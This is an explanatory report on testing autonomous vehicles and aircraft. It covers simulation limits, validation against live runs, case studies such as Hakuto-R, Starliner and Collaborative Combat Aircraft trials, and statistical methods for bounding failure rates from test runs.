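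Teams can also combine a crude simulator with a detailed one that takes more computation. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a search for driving failures in which a program predicts whether the two would agree on each scenario, and uses the prediction to choose between them. On average, the search found up to 2.1 times more failures than testing in the detailed simulator alone. Failures found in the detailed simulator still need checking against reality, because it is also only a simulation.

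### What simulation does well

Finding defects requires the least realism. If the route planner calculates the time home from airspeed instead of ground speed, almost any simulator that includes wind will show the aircraft returning late. An engineer can then find the error in the code without relying on the simulator any further.

Simulation is also good for comparing two versions of the software by running both on the same 1,000 missions with the same random numbers. Suppose the invented aircraft's old software fails 30 times and the new version 18 times. If the simulated gusts are too gentle, both counts are probably too low, but the new version is probably still better. This reasoning fails if the versions rely on different parts of the model. For example, simulated pictures that are sharper than real ones would unfairly favor a new version that navigates more by camera.

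Simulation gives a team stronger grounds for ruling out operating conditions than for approving them. Suppose the simulator leaves out gusts and ice, both of which increase fuel use. If the aircraft runs out of fuel in a simulated headwind of 15 metres per second, it will almost certainly do so in a real one, and the team can exclude that wind without a flight. A simulated landing with ample fuel is weaker evidence, because gusts or ice might have used up the spare fuel.

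Some events, such as an engine failure over a town, are too dangerous to stage. The team can rehearse them in a simulator to check the software's choices and train the operator.

Simulation also helps the team choose live tests. DoD suggests simulating several possible live-test programmes to see which would most efficiently reduce uncertainty about the system's performance. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a way to choose individual scenarios. The method combines many simulated runs with the few results available from the real system to estimate whether the real system would fail in each candidate scenario. This matters when each live run occupies a crew for a day.

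### What more runs cannot supply

A simulator cannot establish an absolute failure rate on its own, mainly because it may leave out effects that cause failures in the real aircraft. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives a target of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for safety-critical tasks, or one failure in 100 million hours, and considers it out of reach for AI components at present. A thousand computers running 53 times faster than real time could simulate that many hours in about 11 weeks. But if the simulator leaves out an effect that makes the real aircraft fail once in a million hours, the true failure rate would be at least 100 times the target, and no simulated run would show it.

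Such an effect could be ordinary. Vibration at one engine power setting, for example, might shake the invented aircraft's camera mount and blur every picture. An engineer who knew about the vibration could add it to the simulator, but would probably fix the mount first. The team is most likely to discover the vibration by flying the aircraft.

Operators are also hard to model. A simulated operator who always answers in five seconds makes the 30-second limit look generous. Real people in a simulator are much more informative, since they can misread a screen or misunderstand a request, but they know a test is under way and expect something to happen. In service, the first request in four hours might arrive while the operator is on the telephone. The team can use the simulator to improve the screen, then measure response times during ordinary shifts.

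DoD's guidebook is inconsistent on the limits of simulation. In a list of the challenges that simulation addresses, it describes simulation as a way to cover "all operational conditions and edge cases". Just before this, it warns that relying too much on simulation may lead to unexpected performance problems in the real world, and that assumptions may not fully represent real complexity. It also advises against replacing live testing with simulation.

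The first statement is true only of conditions that somebody has thought of, modelled and checked, so it does not cover the vibration. A programme manager who quoted it to justify cancelling live flights would be ignoring the warnings around it.

### Validation

Engineers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on driverless cars, describes two kinds of harm it can cause. If the simulator is easier than reality, it hides failures and gives engineers false confidence in the system. It can also produce failures of its own, so that engineers spend time on defects that don't exist.

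Validation measures the gap between the simulator and real flight for a particular use. The best evidence comes from paired runs, in which the team flies a scenario, records the wind, sun, fuel and software version, and repeats the flight in the simulator with the same values. Otherwise, a difference in landing fuel could come from a difference in wind. The team also has to set aside some flights for checking the simulator, because if engineers adjust it until it reproduces 20 flights, its agreement with those 20 is little evidence that it will predict the next one.

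DoD advises comparing the spread of results as well as their averages. For example, the invented aircraft lands in the simulator with an average of 16 minutes of fuel and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of two minutes. If the results follow a normal distribution, about one landing in 740 falls below the ten-minute limit. The table compares these simulated results with two possible sets of real results.

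| | Average fuel at landing | Standard deviation | Landings with less than ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 16 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 in 740 |
| Reality with more variable wind | 16 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 in 44 |
| Reality with a rare wind shift | 16 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 in 98 |

In the first case, the simulated and real averages match exactly, but the real aircraft breaks the limit about 17 times as often as the simulated one. Comparing the spread of the results would probably reveal this after about 20 flights.

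The second reality is harder to detect. On one flight in 100, the wind shifts and the aircraft lands with only six minutes of fuel. The other 99 flights average 16.1 minutes with slightly less spread than in the simulator, so the overall average and standard deviation match the simulator's. The aircraft still breaks the limit more than seven times as often as in the simulator. In 20 live flights, the team has only an 18% chance of encountering the wind shift. It would do better to search weather records for conditions that could cause such a landing, add them to the simulator and test whether the aircraft can handle them.

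Validation also applies only within the conditions the paired runs covered. Suppose the team flew in winds of 2 to 8 metres per second over flat farmland, and the simulator predicted landing fuel to within a minute. That supports using the simulator for fuel calculations in those winds and over similar terrain. It is weak evidence for winds of 12 metres per second, weaker still for mountains, and no evidence that the simulated pictures are realistic enough to test the image model. A useful validation report therefore states the purpose, the range of conditions and the largest acceptable error. When the route, the aircraft or the software changes, someone has to check whether the validation still applies.

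### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

The Hakuto-R lunar lander crashed in April 2023 after its route changed. Its Japanese operator, ispace (2023), reconstructed the accident from flight data. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres. On the way to its landing site, it passed over a cliff about three kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and the altitude measured by its sensors rose sharply.

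The software compared this measurement with its own estimate of the altitude. The gap was larger than the designers had expected, so the software classified the measurement as a sensor error and rejected the sensor's altitude data from then on. Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser rangefinder had been right. The lander was still about five kilometres up when its estimated altitude reached zero. It had slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned for a landing, and continued down slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

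The filter that rejected the data was a safety feature, meant to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed. A test that injected a false altitude would have shown the filter working as designed. To find the problem, testers needed a case in which a surprising measurement was correct. Tests of false satellite signals similarly need runs with a genuine signal.

ispace had run numerous landing simulations. But it changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, a formal check of the detailed design, and this affected the plan for verifying the system. The company concluded that its simulations had not adequately included the lunar environment along the route. The new site lay on the floor of Atlas Crater, which is 87 kilometres wide according to *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*. Nobody had to discover a new physical effect here,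 because orbiting spacecraft had mapped the terrain long before. A simulated descent over an accurate map of the final route could have exposed the error, provided that it also included the altitude sensor and the filter.

The same thing could happen to the invented aircraft if its customer replaced the third site with one behind a ridge. The earlier simulations assumed a clear line between the aircraft and the operator's radio, fairly steady wind and flat ground under the camera. The team should list the results that depended on each assumption and rerun those simulations before flying the new route. Repeating only the flight-path calculation would leave the radio, wind and camera results out of date.

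### Starliner and the missing end-to-end run

Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on its first orbital test flight, an uncrewed mission in December 2019. NASA traced the main problem to the capsule's clock. Starliner should have taken the time from its rocket after the final countdown began, when the rocket sets the correct launch time, but a coding error made it read the time earlier. Burghardt (2020), in *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*, puts the reading at about 11 hours before launch.

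After Starliner separated from the rocket, its software therefore acted as if the mission were at a different stage and did not fire the engines on schedule, 31 minutes into the flight. An intermittent radio fault delayed the controllers' commands. By the time they got the capsule into a stable orbit, it no longer had enough fuel to reach the station, and it landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

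The clock error prompted engineers to review other phases of the flight while the capsule was still in orbit. They found and corrected a second software error, which could have caused the discarded service module to hit the crew capsule. NASA's safety panel warned that this could have led to "catastrophic spacecraft failure", as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel* reports.

Boeing had tested Starliner's mission in segments. The programme manager, John Mulholland, said that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours of computer time, and that the team preferred to run many tests of shorter phases (Weitering, 2020, *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*). He added that Boeing had tested Starliner extensively with the rocket's systems in two laboratories and had considered this adequate at the time.

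Testing the mission in segments had an advantage, because shorter runs let a team try more variations. But each segment needs a starting state, and engineers normally enter a correct one. If a segment starts after separation with the right time on the clock, the test cannot reveal that the capsule would reach that point with the wrong time. Segmented tests are therefore a poor way to check what one phase passes to the next, although they work well for checking what the software does within a phase.

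Where a full run starts also matters. Mulholland promised complete runs before each flight, from launch to docking and from docking to landing. But the clock error arose hours before launch, so a run that began at launch with a correct clock could have missed it again. Boeing's later rehearsal, in April 2021, avoided this problem. According to SciTechDaily, it began 26 hours before launch and continued through docking, landing and power-down.

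For the invented aircraft, a full run should begin before the engine starts. Suppose the software sets its fuel estimate to 120 minutes at take-off, although the aircraft has already burned four minutes' worth while waiting for the runway. Every short run that starts in the air with a correct fuel estimate will pass. A few full runs, alongside thousands of short ones, would reveal the four-minute error.

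A long run also needs realistic components. NASA called for end-to-end tests using emulators (software or equipment that stands in for flight hardware) that are similar enough to the real system to uncover problems. If an emulator supplies the time in a format that the rocket doesn't use, a complete run can pass for the wrong reason. Burghardt reports that the final investigation made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation.

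Better software simulation did not solve Starliner's other problems. Flight tests since 2020 have uncovered helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute anomalies, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of a review by the agency's inspector general. A simulation of the mission software would reveal a leak only if somebody had modelled the parts that leaked. The inspector general also found that NASA had not used its limited contractual rights to Boeing's flight simulator training data, and so had not fully analysed the failures in simulation. A customer who plans to rely on a contractor's simulator should write access to its failed runs into the contract, and then examine those runs.

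### Measuring the gap with a model car

Accidents show that a simulation was wrong in one place, but an experiment can show how often its results differ from reality, and why. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in three artificial set-ups. The first was a complete simulation. In the second, the real car moved but its software received simulated sensor data. The third, which they call mixed reality, blended simulated objects into data from the car's real sensors.

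They tested two driving programs. One was a single neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and speed commands. The other had separate modules for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and controlling the car. Both completed every run on an easy course. The table shows how many runs failed in three harder cases, where a failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

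| Program and course | Complete simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Real car and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular program, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The complete simulation was wrong in all three cases. It produced a false alarm in the first row and false confidence in the other two. Across all three, the simulation had five failures in 16 runs and the real car had seven, so the simulator would look fairly accurate unless each case were compared with its real counterpart.

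Lambertenghi and colleagues then looked for the cause. The simulated car moved differently from the real one. The radius of its left turns was 45% too small, and the distance it travelled at a given throttle was off by 30%. Using the real car removed nearly all of these errors, but the single network still failed all five runs on simulated pictures. For the modular program, the researchers bypassed obstacle detection by giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated car did. The failures on the real track had therefore come from obstacle detection, which was too easy in the simulator.

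The samples are small. If four failures fell at random among the modular program's 16 simulated and real runs, all four would be in the real runs about once in 26 tries. The equivalent figure for the first row is one in 252, so chance is a much weaker explanation there. The car was also a slow model in a tidy room, so the size of the gap is almost no guide to what to expect from a survey aircraft. The method would still transfer well to the aircraft. The team could replace one simulated part at a time with a real one and see when the results change. If the invented aircraft finds the second site in simulation but misses it in flight, the team could play the recorded flight pictures into the simulator. If the simulated aircraft then misses the site too, the simulated pictures were probably too easy.

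### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

When the gap is measurable, the team can correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The team makes N simulated runs and another n runs both in simulation and in reality. The estimated real average is

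(1 ÷ N) × Σ sⱼ + (1 ÷ n) × Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ),

where sⱼ is the score of simulated run j, and rᵢ and sᵢ are the real and simulated scores of pair i. The first term is the simulator's average. The second is its average error in the pairs, which the formula adds back.

Suppose the invented aircraft completes 1,840 of 2,000 simulated missions, or 92%. The team then flies 40 other missions and simulates each of them too. The simulated aircraft completes 37 of the 40 and the real one completes 33, so the correction is (33 − 37) ÷ 40, or −10 percentage points. The corrected success rate is 82%.

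The 40 real flights alone give almost the same estimate, 82.5%. The simulated runs reduce the chance error, but only if the simulator fails on the missions that would also fail in real flight.

| Result | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 40 real flights alone | 6.0 percentage points |
| Corrected; the simulator's three failures are among the real aircraft's seven | 4.8 percentage points |
| Corrected; the simulator's three failures are all on other missions | 7.8 percentage points |

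In the second row, the simulated and real outcomes differ on four missions, and the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 63 real flights. In the third row, they differ on ten, and including the simulator's results makes the estimate worse. The simulated and real success rates are the same in both rows, so the team has to keep each mission's simulated and real results paired. The two totals alone would not show which row applies.

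The method doesn't require an accurate simulator, but the scenarios must be independent random draws from the conditions the team wants to describe, and the missions flown for real must be a random selection from those scenarios. If the crew flies only on calm days, the correction applies only to calm days. The simulated and real missions in each pair must represent the same scenario and use the same software. The guaranteed confidence intervals that Badithela and colleagues calculate require a score with known limits, such as 0 and 1. Engineers must not change the simulator after seeing the paired results, because tuning it to match those flights would make its error look too small.

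Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, the width of their 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real testing alone would have. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. With a second control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was about zero and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

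These savings are useful but modest. To achieve them, the researchers matched random seeds and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real run. They could not fully meet the sampling requirement because their extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes a related method for cars and walking robots that uses the correlation between simulated and real results to reduce chance error. Like the first method, it gives tighter results only when simulation predicts real performance. Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals from this kind of method can be too narrow when there are few real trials.

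Correcting simulator results with paired flights does not make estimates of rare failures reliable. If a failure occurs on one real mission in 1,000 but never in the simulator, 40 paired flights have a 96% chance of missing it, and the correction would then not account for it. The method suits questions about ordinary success rates, but the team needs other evidence for rare disasters.

### Simulators that learned from recordings

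A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the sensors will detect after each action by the vehicle. It is trained on recordings, so nobody has to model every hill and farmhouse by hand. Badithela and colleagues consider such video models an attractive alternative to physics-based simulators, but warn that they still produce false details and reproduce real motion poorly. In a simulated flight of the hypothetical aircraft, a barn might change shape between two passes, or the ground might slide by too slowly for the reported speed.

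Cui and colleagues propose counting separately what the testers requested, what the model produced and what is valid evidence. In their example, someone requests a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only vehicles, so the run does not count towards the request. Suppose the team requests 20 conditions for the invented aircraft. The model produces 16 of them, and 12 of those have at least one plausible run that isn't a duplicate. Valid coverage is then 60%, and reporting only the number of requests would hide the eight conditions that lack valid evidence.

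The researchers also suggest that the team can end a series of runs when recent ones add almost no new valid coverage or kinds of failure, the uncertainty about the failure rate is small, and few runs are artefacts. This is better than stopping after a round number of runs, but a model that can produce only a narrow range of events will also stop producing new ones. The team should therefore try a different simulator before concluding that no new failures remain.

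When Cui and colleagues selected 100 events from their collection of traffic-simulator events for coverage alone, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Their own method selected 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with slightly less coverage. The absence of artefacts is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the method penalised events for the same kind of defect that the researchers then counted. The result shows that good validity labels are useful, but someone still has to supply them.

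When a system fails in a world model, the team can treat the failure as a lead and follow it up in a physics-based simulator or a safe live test. A pass is weak evidence that the system works until paired runs show that the model predicts real results under those conditions. If they do, the team can use the model's runs in the correction formula like those of any other simulator.

The team should also compare the recordings that trained the world model with those that trained the aircraft's software. If both came from the same summer flights, the model may draw snow-covered fields badly, and the image software has never learned to recognise them. The simulated winter tests could then go well because neither network was trained on recordings of real snow.

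## How many live runs are needed, and in what order

Only live runs can show whether a simulator was right, but a flight can destroy the aircraft or hurt someone. Test teams therefore start where a failure would do the least harm and make later flights gradually harder and more realistic. The number of flights they need depends on how low a failure rate they want to demonstrate.

### From substitute aircraft to ordinary users

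Live testing of the hypothetical survey aircraft might build up in five stages. Before the first flight, the team should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage and for stopping, because a crew that is behind schedule will find reasons to carry on.

| Stage | Move up when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| The software flies a crewed light aircraft, with a safety pilot | It completes the route, and the pilot can take over every time | The pilot has to take over for a reason nobody predicted |
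| The real aircraft flies single tasks over a closed range | Turn radius and fuel use match the predictions within an agreed error | The aircraft leaves its planned path |
| It flies whole missions there, with faults, refusals and simulated jamming | The team has explained every failure and retested every repair | It crosses a border or does something nobody can explain |
| It flies over terrain like the customer's, in heat and wind, with simulated traffic | Radio, camera and fuel results hold up in the new conditions | A condition goes beyond what the team has tested |
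| Ordinary operators use it without the developer's help | The planned number of missions meets the pass criteria | Anyone is in danger, or operators lose track of the aircraft |

A failed run doesn't always mean the flights have to stop. If the aircraft photographs the wrong farm, the team can continue with the landing tests. If it turns the wrong way near the border, the team should stop flying until it knows why, even if the aircraft stayed inside the border. Raising one condition at a time also helps. If fuel use in a wind of 8 metres per second already differs from the prediction, the team shouldn't try 11 yet.

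The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, is an example of a substitute with safety pilots. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used it between December 2022 and September 2023 to test programs that had learned to dogfight in simulation. By the end, the programs were flying the X-62A against a crewed F-16, as close as 2,000 feet. According to DARPA, the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. The team made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. This was a good way to improve the software quickly, but it means the flights tested more than one version.

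On 11 December 2025, the US Navy used two BQM-177As, which normally serve as flying targets, as a cheaper substitute. Controlled by Shield AI's Hivemind software, they defended patrol areas off California, according to Southern Maryland News Net. They followed a virtual F/A-18 fighter and faced two simulated opponents. In August the Navy had checked only the basic flight controls and behaviours. The December flights could test whether the software responded sensibly to its leader and to intruders without risking a fighter, but not how it would fly a different aircraft with other sensors. The Navy's account does not include the number of runs or failures.

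The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters, are further along. Anduril builds the YFQ-44A and General Atomics the YFQ-42A. Weapons testing followed the traditional order. FlightGlobal's *USAF begins weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A was carrying inert missiles in February 2026. Testers then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon in a simulated environment before the aircraft fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. A human operator decides on every release. The YFQ-42A has since fired at a digital target from its internal bay, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

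The number of aircraft also rose in steps. In October, an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A broad instructions and left its software to work out the manoeuvres (ExecutiveGov, *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*). Several of these aircraft flew in formation for the first time in November (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). They used Hivemind, as the Navy's target drones had. By 3 December, two of each type had left for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force. Trevithick and Altman (2026) point out in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the flight of roughly 1,785 miles to Florida itself tested range and planning.

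The Air Force involved ordinary users much earlier than usual. In an April exercise, operators rather than engineers or test pilots controlled every YFQ-44A sortie, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Operational testers also observed a later exercise at Creech Air Force Base to collect data for fielding decisions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests collaborative combat aircraft at Creech AFB*. Early users can find a confusing screen or an impractical refuelling procedure while it is still easy to change. But the Air Force awarded production contracts in June, before the formation flight and the large exercise, so those tests could not inform the first order. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, called an 85% solution now "infinitely better than a 100% solution that never arrives".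 However, the alternative is usually a better solution some months later, and whether it is worth waiting for depends heavily on what the missing 15% includes.

The programme also had to ground the YFQ-42A for six weeks after one crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed after the company had changed the software and technical authorities had endorsed the change. Ground tests and work with the YFQ-44A continued during the grounding.

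According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), this autopilot is separate from the mission software that selects manoeuvres. Testing that mission software on a substitute aircraft would therefore not have revealed the fault, however many flights were made. The Air Force argues that the crash supports its policy of taking risks in testing instead of in operations. This policy is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, as long as flights stop after a crash until someone has found the cause.

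### What soldiers found in the Mojave Desert

Tests with ordinary users expose the whole system to conditions that a developer may not have thought of. In July 2026, the US Army and its allies took nearly 10,000 troops and more than 90 technologies and concepts to Fort Irwin, California, for a ten-day experiment called Project Convergence Capstone 6. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026) cites a British report of temperatures up to 50.5 °C.

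Some of the Army's Starlink satellite terminals overheated and passed less data. Soldiers cooled the antennas with wet T-shirts, which their division commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, confirmed in Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026). DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), an eyewitness report, says Anduril's Bolt-M drone also overheated if it stayed in the air too long while searching for targets. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was working on the hardware, software and procedures.

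Batteries caused two problems. The lithium-ion batteries in drones and ground robots performed poorly in the heat, and according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the news site Minval, some ran down and would not recharge. They were also heavy. One team of scouts tried to carry 11 batteries and a drone's case to an observation post on the first day, arrived exhausted, and settled on two. A simulation that gave the drone a fresh battery whenever it landed would have greatly overestimated how long this team could keep watch.

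Radio links failed behind desert ridges higher than those the soldiers knew from Colorado, and sometimes a scout had to carry an antenna uphill to regain contact. Jamming disturbed the video until operators flew higher. One soldier had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles. The soldiers shared the airspace with other aircraft and chose short flights to get more practice, so this doesn't prove that the advertised figure is false.

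The exercise also used simulation to supply neighbouring divisions, extra enemy forces and enough messages to load the command network. But Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, reports that the Army is still developing its models of denied and degraded networks. Even engineers who had thought of the heat and the ridges would have struggled to predict that a tired team would leave nine batteries behind.

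People mostly flew these drones by hand, so the exercise revealed more about hardware, links and crews than about autonomous decisions. It was also poorly suited to measuring failure rates or finding causes, because soldiers were still learning, the opponent acted freely, and conditions kept changing. The developers had to stay out of the training area, which made the test more realistic but made it harder to tell an operator's mistake from a fault. When a soldier reported a 30-second delay with Teledyne's Rogue 1 drone, the company called the report "suspect". To settle such questions, Army evaluators paired soldiers' comments about the command network with its digital logs. The need for such checks is a good reason to record data even in an informal trial.

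The team also has to decide how to count a workaround. Cooling terminals with wet T-shirts may be a sensible alternative to buying ones that cost four times as much, but it requires ice water and someone to replace the shirts. Neither would be available if the invented aircraft's ground radio stands unattended on a hill. The report should therefore give the results with and without the workaround. After that, the team can put the radio in a heated chamber to find the temperature at which it fails, which is much cheaper than another ten days of testing in the desert.

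### The bound from runs without a failure

Suppose the invented aircraft completes 30 missions without a failure. Its true failure probability could still be well above zero. If that probability is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 9.5%, the chance of 30 clean runs is 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. An aircraft that fails more often than that would produce such a series less than one time in 20. Testers therefore say that 30 clean runs show, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is no higher than 9.5%. For any number of clean runs, the bound is

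p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3 ÷ n once n is above about 30.

| Clean runs | Highest failure probability at 95% confidence | Flying time at 53 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 27 hours |
| 59 | 5% | About 52 hours |
| 299 | 1% | About 11 days without a break |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 110 days without a break |

The 9.5% is an upper bound on the aircraft's failure rate, not an estimate of it. The aircraft may never fail, but 30 clean runs can't rule out nine failures for a customer who plans 100 missions. At four flights a day, the runs in the last row would take about two years, so live tests alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates for most new systems.

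One failure in 30 runs raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from 9.5% to 14.9%. To demonstrate a failure rate of at most 5% at the same confidence, a team needs 93 runs if it plans to allow one failure and 124 if it plans to allow two.

### How the assumptions break

These figures hold only if the runs are independent, the software stays the same, and the team draws its scenarios at random from the conditions of actual use, but real test programmes often violate all three requirements.

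Hand-picked scenarios distort the estimated failure rate most. Suppose one in five of the customer's missions takes place on a hot afternoon, when the invented aircraft's radio overheats and ruins two in five of those missions. The true failure rate across all missions is 8%. A crew that flies only on cool, calm mornings will never see this failure. Extra flights will make its wrong estimate look more precise, because it will report a rate of at most 5% after 59 clean flights and at most 1% after 299.

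A team that chooses only hard scenarios may be wrong about which ones are hard. Tests of eight driving autopilots showed that software can pass a critical case and still fail an easier one. The team should also keep runs from a covering array or an automated search out of this calculation.

A software update breaks the assumption that every run tested the same system. Suppose the team makes 40 clean flights, installs an update and makes 19 more. Counting all 59 gives an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, but the new version has flown only 19 times, which gives 14.6%. It may be fair to keep some credit for the first 40 if engineers can show that the change could not affect the mission, but such arguments need caution because a software release made Waymo's cars drive past school buses.

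General Atomics had an even longer record, with more than nine million flight hours on its Predator line of aircraft by its own count. Its YFQ-42A still crashed because of a newly designed autopilot, as the company's president explained in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Those hours are good evidence that the company can build reliable aircraft, but they couldn't show that new software calculated this aircraft's centre of gravity correctly.

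Runs can also depend on each other. Suppose a crew makes 60 clean flights in 12 days, five a day, with the same weather and route within each day. If the flights are independent, the bound is 4.9%. In the worst case, all five flights on a day succeed or fail together, so the crew has effectively made 12 tests and the bound is 22%. The right figure is usually between the two. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a calculation that allows for doubt about independence. With that doubt included, early results can be a sign that runs are correlated in a system that still fails too often. The simplest remedy is to spread flights over more days, routes and operators, even if this makes each flight slower to arrange.

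### When to stop a series

A team that fixes the number of runs beforehand should not add more after a bad result. Suppose it plans 59 flights with no failures allowed, and one fails. It could extend the test to 93 flights, which allows one failure, and then to 124 if there is a second. Each target is correct if the team chose it at the start. But trying them in sequence raises the chance that an aircraft with a true failure rate of 5% will pass, from 4.8% with one attempt to 7.5% with two and 9.3% with three.

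Sequential tests let the team check the results after every run without raising the risk of a wrong conclusion. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, then calculates after each run which rate fits the results better.

For the invented aircraft, the team treats a 1% failure rate as acceptable and 10% as unacceptable, and allows about a 5% risk of error in either direction. Each clean run adds one point to the score and each failure subtracts 24.2. The team accepts the aircraft at 30.9 points and rejects it at −30.9. With no failures, it accepts after 31 runs. With one early failure, it needs 56 clean runs. It rejects the aircraft if a second failure occurs by run 19. If the true failure rate is 10%, this has a 58% chance of happening, and it would save the team many flights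 that could only have confirmed a bad result.

Acceptance after 31 runs doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1%. The test only distinguishes an aircraft that fails about once in 100 missions from one that fails about once in ten. If the true rate is in between, the test can continue for many runs without reaching a decision, so the team should set a maximum number of runs and decide in advance what happens if the test reaches it.

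This rule is also separate from the safety rule. A crash should stop the flights immediately, whatever the score. A repair then changes the software, so the score goes back to zero. In a fast-moving programme this may happen every week, and it makes sense to postpone the formal series until the software is stable. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) covers a test in July 2026 of drones that ram other drones. Operators and Army officials concluded that the targeting software needed more development before production, which is a conclusion that doesn't require 59 flights.

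### Adding earlier evidence

The bound does not account for evidence from before the first flight, although the team has usually seen thousands of simulated missions and perhaps a similar aircraft in service. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with new results, but they need a starting probability for every possible failure rate, which earlier evidence rarely gives exactly.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The team states only its confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some low value, ε. The calculation then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target b is at least

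θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the hypothetical aircraft fails on no more than 5% of missions. If it is already 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, it needs 31 failure-free runs instead of 59. With 90% initial confidence it needs 15, and with 50% it still needs 59. A team that starts with 95% confidence needs none, so a slightly optimistic initial estimate can eliminate the whole test programme.

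The starting figure therefore needs its own evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests starting with the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use. Simulated operation without failures can strengthen this confidence if the simulator is valid for the purpose. A new kind of autonomous aircraft may have hardly any similar systems to count. Someone outside the development team should set the figure before the flights begin.

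*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that, with fairly high prior confidence, the method could reduce the testing required for driverless cars to a feasible amount. This applies only if no failures occur. If one flight of the invented aircraft fails, and the team had assumed that no such aircraft could do better than one failure in 10,000, the same 80% starting confidence now leads to a requirement of 153 runs in total, compared with 93 under the ordinary method. The failure counts heavily because it was so unlikely under the team's original belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives a more extreme example in which, with 43 assumed deaths, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

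### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo has far more driving data than any test programme. Sataua reports in Fortune that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough over that distance that chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the result is strong evidence that the cars have on average been much safer than human drivers in the places where Waymo operates. However, the company made the comparison itself, and the exact percentage depends on which human drivers it counts as comparable.

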